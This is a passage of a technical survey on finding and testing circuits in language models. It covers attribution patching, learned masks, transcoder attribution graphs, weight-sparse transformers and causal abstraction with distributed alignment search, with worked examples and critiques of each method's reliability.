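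EAP-IG still makes errors. On the John and Mary task with logit difference as the metric, its circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real activation patching soon passed 0.8. The problem may be worse in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG and ACDC circuits of the same size in models with more than 160 million parameters. The EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for the ACDC circuits. A researcher who uses EAP-IG because ACDC is too slow should at least compare the two once, on a smaller model or a reduced graph.

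### Learning a mask

A third approach gives every component or edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and trains these numbers while leaving the model's weights alone. At 1, an edge carries its clean activation, at 0 its corrupted one, and in between a mixture. Training minimises

difference from the full model's output + λ × size of the circuit

so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the researcher rounds every number to 0 or 1. Because the numbers change together, this method can in principle take account of interactions that an edge-by-edge search misses.

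Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, subnetwork probing, and found it competitive with ACDC. They also ran the methods on networks after resetting their trained weights. Subnetwork probing could partly match the output of these networks too, especially when it replaced activations with zeros, which suggests it is more likely to find circuits that don't exist. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure the same risk for probes.

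*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) learns a mask over edges instead of whole components and scales to CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than the models automated searches usually handle. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), this method requires extra memory and a modified version of the model's architecture.

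A quick pruning step can also shorten a search. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first discarded heads whose inputs differed little between clean and corrupted prompts, weighting the difference by the size of the head's weights. It then combined the remaining heads with those kept by an ordinary pruning method, which reduced the search space by 56% on average. Path patching on this smaller space took 60–93% less time than on the full model. Pruning alone gave circuits that were too large, because it doesn't account for how heads pass information to one another.

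### The same circuit under different scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the activations outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced them with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used ordinary John and Mary sentences, which repeat one of the names, heads outside the circuit would still have carried the information that some name appears twice, and this would have counted toward the circuit's score.

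The choice of replacement activations can even determine whether a search succeeds. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers produced by Tracr, a tool that converts a program into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. ACDC did poorly when it patched in activations from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuit perfectly, at any threshold, when it patched in zeros. Zeros are usually the worse choice in trained language models. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Miller and colleagues (2024) showing that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods.

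The normalised faithfulness score also depends on how the prompts are corrupted. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and a circuit has lost all preference between the two names, so its logit difference is 0. If the corrupted prompts use unrelated names and also give 0, the circuit scores 0. If they swap the two names and give −3.56, it scores (0 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 0.5, which looks like partial success even though the circuit can't do the task. Averaging can also hide errors, because a circuit that is overconfident on half the prompts and underconfident on the rest may have the same average logit difference as the model. Comparing the outputs prompt by prompt, for instance by KL divergence, would reveal these errors.

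Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a circuit that determines whether a sentence should continue with a living agent. They compared pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". Their metric was the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things and events. They used EAP-IG and kept the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

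Punzo and colleagues compared each circuit with random sets of the same number of edges, which scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. They also repeated the search on three samples of prompts and got largely the same edges. The circuits are therefore unlikely to be accidents of the search. But they kept only the 45–50% of pairs that each model got right, so the circuits explain only the models' successes. The circuits also transferred unevenly to other tests of animacy, so Punzo and colleagues don't present them as a general mechanism for animacy.

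### Benchmarks and toolkits

Scoring a search against a circuit that researchers found by hand gives it credit for repeating their mistakes. Testing on compiled models, whose circuits are known, avoids this problem. Edge Pruning exactly recovered both Tracr circuits it was tested on, which is stronger evidence than agreement with a published circuit. Failure on a compiled model is a reason to doubt a search. But these models are tiny and may lack the redundancy that makes trained models hard to analyse, so a search that succeeds on them still needs testing on other models.

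InterpBench and MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, rank search methods on fixed sets of tasks, so the methods' scores can be compared. Seth and colleagues note that neither benchmark accepts a researcher's own data, but their toolkit, CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, does. They have tested six of its 13 search algorithms on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and validated the other seven only on the John and Mary task in GPT-2. CircuitKIT reports several diagnostics for each circuit because a single faithfulness score depends so much on the ablation.

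CircuitKIT can also generate the corrupted half of a prompt pair from a clean prompt. This saves a lot of work, but anyone using it to support a claim about an operator should read a sample of the pairs to check that only the operator changes. Two of the algorithms need no corrupted prompts. One trains a mask on clean prompts alone, and the other tracks how much of each activation comes from a chosen source. Without a contrast between prompts, they are less able to separate the operator from everything else the model needs to answer.

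### Who names the parts?

The three circuit scores depend on which components are in the circuit, not on what the heads are called. If Wang and colleagues had called their duplicate token heads "verb detectors", the circuit would still have kept 87% of the logit difference, and its completeness and minimality would have been the same. The evidence for the names comes from other experiments, such as the copying test, the position and name signals, and the behaviour on random text.

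Automated searches widen this gap because they return a circuit without those experiments. Conmy and colleagues explicitly leave interpreting the components to a later step, and *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of interpretations the major drawback of automated methods. Labels borrowed from an earlier paper still depend on that paper's tests. If ACDC returns a head that Wang and colleagues called a name mover, but the task or model is different from theirs, the label may be untested in the new setting.

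In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the naming as well. They gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a published circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments such as activation patching and the logit lens, wrote new prompts and revised its hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for a description in a single step. For six circuits, GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

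Both systems did fairly well, and letting the agent design experiments didn't consistently improve the results. More importantly, matching the published labels proves little, because Claude could list the heads of the John and Mary circuit and their functions from memory when asked directly. This problem would have been easy to miss, since Claude hadn't mentioned it during the analysis and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. To test how much the systems relied on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than about 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the systems weren't relying only on memory. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the model remembered the answers or that enough of the real pattern was still visible.

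Some of the published labels were doubtful. Earlier work had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as a previous token head. The agent didn't find this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published description.

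They therefore proposed a test that needs no human labels. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes. They then scored each grouping, on a scale from −1 to 1, by how much more interchangeable heads were within a group than across groups. For the John and Mary circuit, the published classes scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. In a task about the colours of objects, the published classes scored only 0.02, so heads that shared a label were hardly more interchangeable than heads that didn't.

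The swap test can make unimportant heads look alike, because exchanging two heads that barely affect the output changes little, whatever each of them does. It also gives a group of interchangeable heads the same score whether the group's label is right or wrong. To test the label, a researcher has to use it to predict what each head should do on inputs that the search didn't use, and then run the model on those inputs.

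## Circuits made of learned features or sparse weights

The John and Mary circuit consists of whole attention heads, but a whole head can be the wrong unit to assign a role to. Some heads seem to have several functions, like the Llama heads that Nguyen and colleagues linked to reading both facts and rules. A function can also be spread over many components. For example, the neurons in GPT-2's MLP block 10 compute greater-than together.

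Single neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by learning a new set of features for an existing model, and by training models whose own components are easier to interpret.

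### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once, so only a few are active at each token. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a programming language.

These features describe what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it back through an MLP block tends to produce an unmanageably large circuit. They instead use a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a wide layer with few active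 features. Each feature has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds to the residual stream, so the transcoder can replace the block. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

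a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. On average, 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

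### Building an attribution graph

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". To explain an output like this, Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph:

1. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.
3. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original MLP output.
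4. Calculate the linear effect of every active feature on every later one and on the output.
5. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
6. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Freezing makes everything between two features linear, so the edge from feature s to feature t is simply

edge = activation of s × weight from s to t

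where the weight adds up all the paths through the stream and the frozen heads. Suppose two features with activations 2 and 1 feed into a third with weights 0.6 and −0.3. The edges are 1.2 and −0.3, and the third feature receives 0.9, which JumpReLU then compares with its threshold.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes but only 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand. In the acronym graph, for example, they group three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter matters here. In the simplified graph, paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, then to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the "Digital" or "Analytics" features, the features promoting "DA" weakened, as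 expected from the graph.

Some of this agreement is built into the method. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another depends on the same weights that gave the edge its value, so an intervention is almost certain to confirm that value. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the effects further downstream as the real test. They also usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the output noticeably. Their experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

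### How much the graph leaves out

When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks with the largest transcoder, without freezing attention or adding error terms, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80% confident. Transcoder reconstruction error averaged 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku.

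With frozen attention and error terms, the substitute matches the original exactly on the given prompt. This match isn't evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms make up any difference. The error terms also have no inputs in the graph, so their contribution is unexplained. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for important nodes that receive most of their input from features. One example graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although scores from different models and prompts aren't directly comparable.

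Comparing interventions is more informative. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed considerably more in later layers, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable for one or two steps than for a long chain from prompt to answer.

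Some graphs miss the step that matters most:

| Prompt | What the graph shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" | The earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" | Why the model attended to that word |
| A multiple-choice question about the end of World War II | Features for option B promote "B" | How the model knew that 1945 was right |
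| A request for malware in garbled spelling | Features related to refusal | What activated them, because nearly all nodes on the garbled text are error terms |

The first two failures come from freezing attention, and they are a serious problem for an operator such as "filter", which a model might carry out largely by choosing where to attend. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach seldom yields simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads.

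Researchers also have to name features, and the names can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve, so "say 'during'" describes a group of features at best. When they studied addition problems, where they could check every input, they found they had mislabelled several features by judging them from text examples.

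### Are the features really in the model?

A transcoder may reproduce an MLP block's output through a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder they tested clearly outperformed neurons with weak activations set to zero. More recent work makes the case for learned features less clear. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits traced through ordinary MLP neurons performed as well as equally sparse circuits made of autoencoder features. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), that comparison used subject–verb agreement, so the result may not hold for more complicated operators.

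Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many features that each nearly copy a single neuron. These "neuron features" are a minority of each dictionary but account for around half or more of feature activations in late layers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP block, the matrices that give the rate at which each output changes with each input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for the other features.

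They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 features from one run had a close match in the other, and nearly half of those were neuron features. In one training setup, many of the unmatched features had stayed close to their random starting directions. A claim about such a feature's role could therefore depend on the arbitrary choice of starting values.

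Shabalin and Piotrowski then built a substitute from the most active neurons and a learned linear correction. It predicted MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely. Evidently, reconstructing MLP outputs more accurately doesn't guarantee a better account of the model's behaviour.

Transcoders still have some advantages. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are about as easy to interpret as features when strongly active, but harder at lower activations. The Jacobian test covers only very small changes, and the evidence against cross-layer transcoders comes from two small examples that Shabalin and Piotrowski call preliminary. Ameisen and colleagues had already conceded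 that a transcoder can reconstruct outputs accurately without using the model's mechanism, and that neurons can replace features in the rest of their method. Anyone who bases a role claim on a learned feature should at least check that the feature reappears when the transcoder is retrained.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the substitute by training models that are easier to interpret. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers that make up the stream. A node in a circuit is one neuron or channel, and an edge is one nonzero weight.

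The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They fixed every other node at its mean activation over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

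The clearest circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive on both single and double opening quotes, so it detects a quote of either kind.
2. Another neuron in that block is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector's signal as its key. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening quote.
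4. The same head uses the type signal as its value. It copies a positive or negative number to the last token, which favours the matching closing quote.

Each step here follows from particular weights, whereas Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments to work out what the heads in the John and Mary circuit do. But the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between the components in these steps and the rest of the network. Some nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so their names are reliable only for this task.

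Across the tasks, the circuits met the target loss with everything else ablated, so they were sufficient. Ablating only their nodes severely damaged the intact model's performance, so they were also necessary. A circuit can be sufficient without being fully necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 prompts from simple stories. On average, the circuits fully reproduced the probability of the target word, but in five cases removing the circuit left more than 20% of that probability, which suggests that the model had other ways to produce the answer.

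Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict new errors. To decide how many brackets should close a list, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. A long list should dilute the average and cause errors. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Like the errors that Wang and colleagues predicted on the John and Mary task, these failures are better evidence for the proposed algorithm than ablation scores are.

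The circuits still fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which activations the explanation treats as equivalent must be interchangeable. The search also rescaled each circuit's final logits, and the researchers are unsure whether this is justified.

### The cost, and the way back to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

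Removing weights from a finished model would take much less compute, but may not help. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image models and found that the models' weights formed more distinct groups, but the circuits for recognising each class were no smaller. Training under the sparsity constraint seems to matter. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in models trained this way can be explained one by one, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

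To connect a sparse circuit to an existing four-layer dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar intervention on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated signal can influence the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model closes strings by the same steps as the sparse model.

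With either approach, researchers can make a more specific claim about a part's role by proposing what it responds to, what it passes on and which parts receive its output. Attribution graphs make this possible for a model that people use, but the proposal applies only to a substitute model until interventions in the original confirm it. The weights of a sparse model show its connections directly, but researchers need separate evidence to claim that another model performs the same operation. To show that a commercial model computes "not", a researcher could use either method to choose what to test, but should base the claim on interventions in that model.

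## Testing a circuit against a proposed algorithm

An intervention is most informative when the researcher has worked out beforehand what the operator would do with the changed value. Ordinary patching checks whether the output moves towards the other prompt's answer. Causal abstraction compares the network with a written algorithm, and the algorithm often predicts an answer that neither prompt would give on its own.

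### From an algorithm to a prediction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the algorithm and the network as sets of variables, with a function that computes each variable from earlier ones. An alignment between the two assigns each of the algorithm's variables a non-overlapping set of neurons and specifies which activations represent which value. Neurons with no counterpart in the algorithm go into a leftover set.

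Suppose a model adds three numbers, a + b + c, and a researcher suspects that it holds the partial sum a + b at a certain site. The test is called an interchange intervention. It needs a base input, here (1, 2, 3), and a source input, here (4, 5, 7):

1. Run the algorithm on the source and take its value for a + b, which is 9. Put this value into the algorithm's run on the base, which then returns 9 + 3 = 12.
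2. Patch the site's activation from the network's source run into its base run.
3. Check whether the network also answers 12.

Other hypotheses about the same site predict other answers:

| What the site holds | Value in the source run | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | None | 6 |
| a | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| a + b + c | 16 | 16 |

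All these hypotheses give the same sums on ordinary prompts, so only the swap can distinguish them, and only if the researcher chooses the inputs well. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the a + b and b + c hypotheses both predict 12, because a and c have changed by the same amount from the original input.

One match could be luck, so the researcher repeats the test on many pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

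IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's answer after swap i = algorithm's answer after swap i]

The term in brackets is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 170 of 200 swaps match, the IIA is 0.85. Geiger and colleagues point out that when the base and source are the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. Some pairs of different inputs are nearly as uninformative. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 7) have the same a + b, so the predicted answer is still 6, and patching a site that has no effect on the output will count as a match. For a true-or-false variable, this can happen on half of the pairs, so the IIA needs to be compared with the score of a patch that does nothing.

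Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two results agree. They built a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer hold the first result and four others hold the second. Take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base, for which the answer is "false", and (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source. Replacing the first four neurons' activations on the base with those from the source should change the first result to "no match". Neither pair then counts as matching, so the answer should become "true", and it does. There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 531,441 ways to choose a base and a source for each of the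 two results. The network and the algorithm give the same answer for all of them.

In Geiger and colleagues' procedure, the researcher stipulates that an activation means whatever the algorithm computes on the input that produced it. The researcher never reads "true" or "false" from those four neurons, and the only evidence for the stipulation comes from the outputs.

### Learning where a variable is stored

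A network can store several variables across the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. It stores the inputs in two neurons, but along axes tilted by 20°, so each neuron contains some of both. It outputs "true" when a weighted sum of the two neurons equals 2. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping in the source's x₁ should give (1, 1) and the output "true". Swapping in the source's first neuron instead gives a sum of 1.77, and the network outputs "false". The swap works if the researcher first rotates the axes back by 20°.

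In a real network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

1. Choose a site, a variable of the algorithm and the number of dimensions k that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the activations at that site.
3. For each pair of inputs, rotate both activations, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back and let the model finish its run.
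4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the model becomes more likely to give the algorithm's predicted answer. The model's own weights stay fixed.
5. Measure IIA on pairs that the training did not use.

When k is 1, the method amounts to learning one unit-length direction v, and the patched activation is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a rotation of the activations under which a network trained on hierarchical equality uses the obvious algorithm. Inspecting the network's weights doesn't reveal whether it uses that algorithm.

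In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) applied DAS to the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. The position signal from the S-inhibition heads has only two values, first name or second, so it could lie along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues searched for that direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token. They trained it on two sentence templates and tested it on a third with new names, objects and places.

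Patching along the direction they found gave the other name the higher logit on 74.8% of the test prompts. On average, it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, where 100% would make the two logits equal and anything higher reverses their order. Other experiments connect the direction to known parts of the circuit. Of all the heads and MLP blocks, only the S-inhibition heads write different amounts along it when the order of the names changes. The direction also lies mostly in the part of the residual stream that the name movers' queries can read. These results support the claim better than the 74.8% alone because they identify which components write and read the variable in ordinary runs.

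### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction that works for the wrong reason. For example, a site might have two dimensions. The first is 1 on prompts of type A and −1 on prompts of type B, but it has no effect on later computation. The second is 0 on every prompt, though a positive value would make A's answer more likely. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B.

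Suppose we patch from A into B along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's activation and gives (0, 1). The second dimension now has a value that no prompt produces, and the model gives A's answer. Patching the first dimension alone would not change the output, because the model doesn't read that dimension. Patching the second alone would replace 0 with 0, and patching both in full would give (1, 0), which also leaves the output unchanged. Only the diagonal patch changes the output, because it uses the difference along the unread dimension to activate a normally dormant pathway.

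They expect this wherever an MLP block that plays no part in a task sits between two components that do. The block's neurons receive information from the stream, so some direction in their activations will distinguish the prompts. The block also has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so many directions have no effect on its output, while others could write almost anything to the stream.

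MLP block 8 in GPT-2 small lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. DAS found a direction among its neurons that seemed to carry the order of the names. The table compares this direction with the one in the residual stream. The "readable part" of a direction is what remains after removing everything that doesn't affect the next step. That step is the block's output matrix for the neuron direction and the name movers' queries for the residual stream direction.

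| What is patched | Fall in logit difference (%) | Preferences reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its readable part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole stream at that token | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in MLP block 8 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its readable part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| All neurons in MLP block 8 | −8 | 0.0 |

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect under both checks, while the one in the MLP block loses most of it. Swapping the entire MLP block makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Makelov and colleagues then repeated the search on an MLP block with random weights. They added the change that the patch made in this block's output to the real block's output, and DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. The success of such a patch evidently depends more on where the block sits than on anything it learned.

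Makelov and colleagues also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction so that patching along it from one fact's prompt would make the model give that fact's answer to the other prompt. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum should make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patches changed the answers, but patching only the readable parts of the directions did not, and swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. This result is much easier to get when a direction is fitted to just two prompts, and they suggest that the effect is strongest when the training set is small. They also prove that each patch has an equivalent edit to the block's output weights, which may explain why other researchers could edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

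Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling any of this an illusion. (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that the readable-part test also rejects directions that everyone accepts. Their example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit obviously carries the number. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching the whole third unit gives an output of 5, but patching only its readable part gives 1.8.

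The example is a fair criticism of the test, though not quite for the reason given. The dormant direction in this network, an equal mixture of the first two units, also gives 5, and its readable part gives 2.6. By the test's measure, the dormant direction is therefore more genuine than the obvious one. Wu and colleagues add that the code of Makelov and colleagues rescales the readable part to unit length, and they expect this to make the problem worse. But with rescaling, both readable parts give 5, so both directions pass the test. With or without rescaling, the test can't correctly tell the two directions apart here, because the output is a single number and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. An MLP block with hundreds of outputs doesn't have this limitation.

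Wu and colleagues also see no reason why a genuine representation should avoid dimensions that later components ignore. Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and a swap will move them along those directions too. They further object that an IIA of 4.2% looks like a failure to find any structure, because GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the prompts right. In their own work on Alpaca, a language model solving a simple reasoning task, they report IIA of around 85%, even on unfamiliar kinds of input.

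Makelov and colleagues reply in an appendix that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so changing one direction in one component is unlikely to reverse the answer by itself. The objection is also weaker for factual recall, where the patches did change the answers. A claim about an operator doesn't depend much on whether "illusion" is the right word. If swapping everything in MLP block 8 doesn't move the answer towards the other name, there is little reason to think the model normally uses the block to carry the names' order. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch, and checking which components write to the direction and which read it.

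### When the map can be anything

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to expose the variable. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from activations to variables can instead be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions.

| Condition | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|
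| The possible inputs are countable | Yes, since texts are finite strings |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations | Almost surely for an untrained transformer with exact arithmetic, and approximately in practice |
| In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output | Apparently, though it can fail in theory |
| The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the algorithm's steps | Probably, if the network is large |
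| The network solves the task | Usually, or nobody would be studying it |

The second and third conditions matter most. If every activation identifies its input, the mixed coordinates after a swap can still contain enough information to determine the algorithm's output. A sufficiently flexible map can turn them into an activation that makes the network give that output. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to convert the activation it receives into an output.

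Under the theorem, such a map exists, but it may not be learnable from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity: one that leaves the neurons unchanged, linear maps as in DAS, and non-linear maps made of reversible neural networks. On hierarchical equality with a small trained network, the two equality results were easy to find with linear maps in the early layers and much harder to find in the third. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network holds the results disappeared. The most complex map also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

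They saw the same thing in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the John and Mary task. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. Non-linear maps reached essentially perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The largest model begins to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA throughout training. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, although the score was sometimes higher.

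Choosing which maps to allow involves the same trade-off as with probes. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss anything the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they will find any algorithm they look for.

Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution, but suggest using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise making some explicit trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy. Researchers disagree about how far linearity can be assumed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can represent sequences non-linearly, but that no pretrained large language model was then known to realise a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. In their own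 results, the linear map improves alongside the model, which they intuitively take to favour a linear encoding, though they admit they can't justify this formally.

Testing on new inputs is a more practical constraint. When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, the non-linear map's IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised the training names. Holding out names or numbers takes little work, and so does fitting the same map to an untrained copy of the model, a control also used for probes.

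*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards, which it says reduce the problem without removing it. The first is to give each variable a separate part of the system, as Geiger and colleagues do. The second is to penalise maps that implicitly treat a causal influence as absent. The third is to change several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single swaps miss. In the addition example, this could mean taking a + b from one source and c from another.

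### Linear maps and blocks of features

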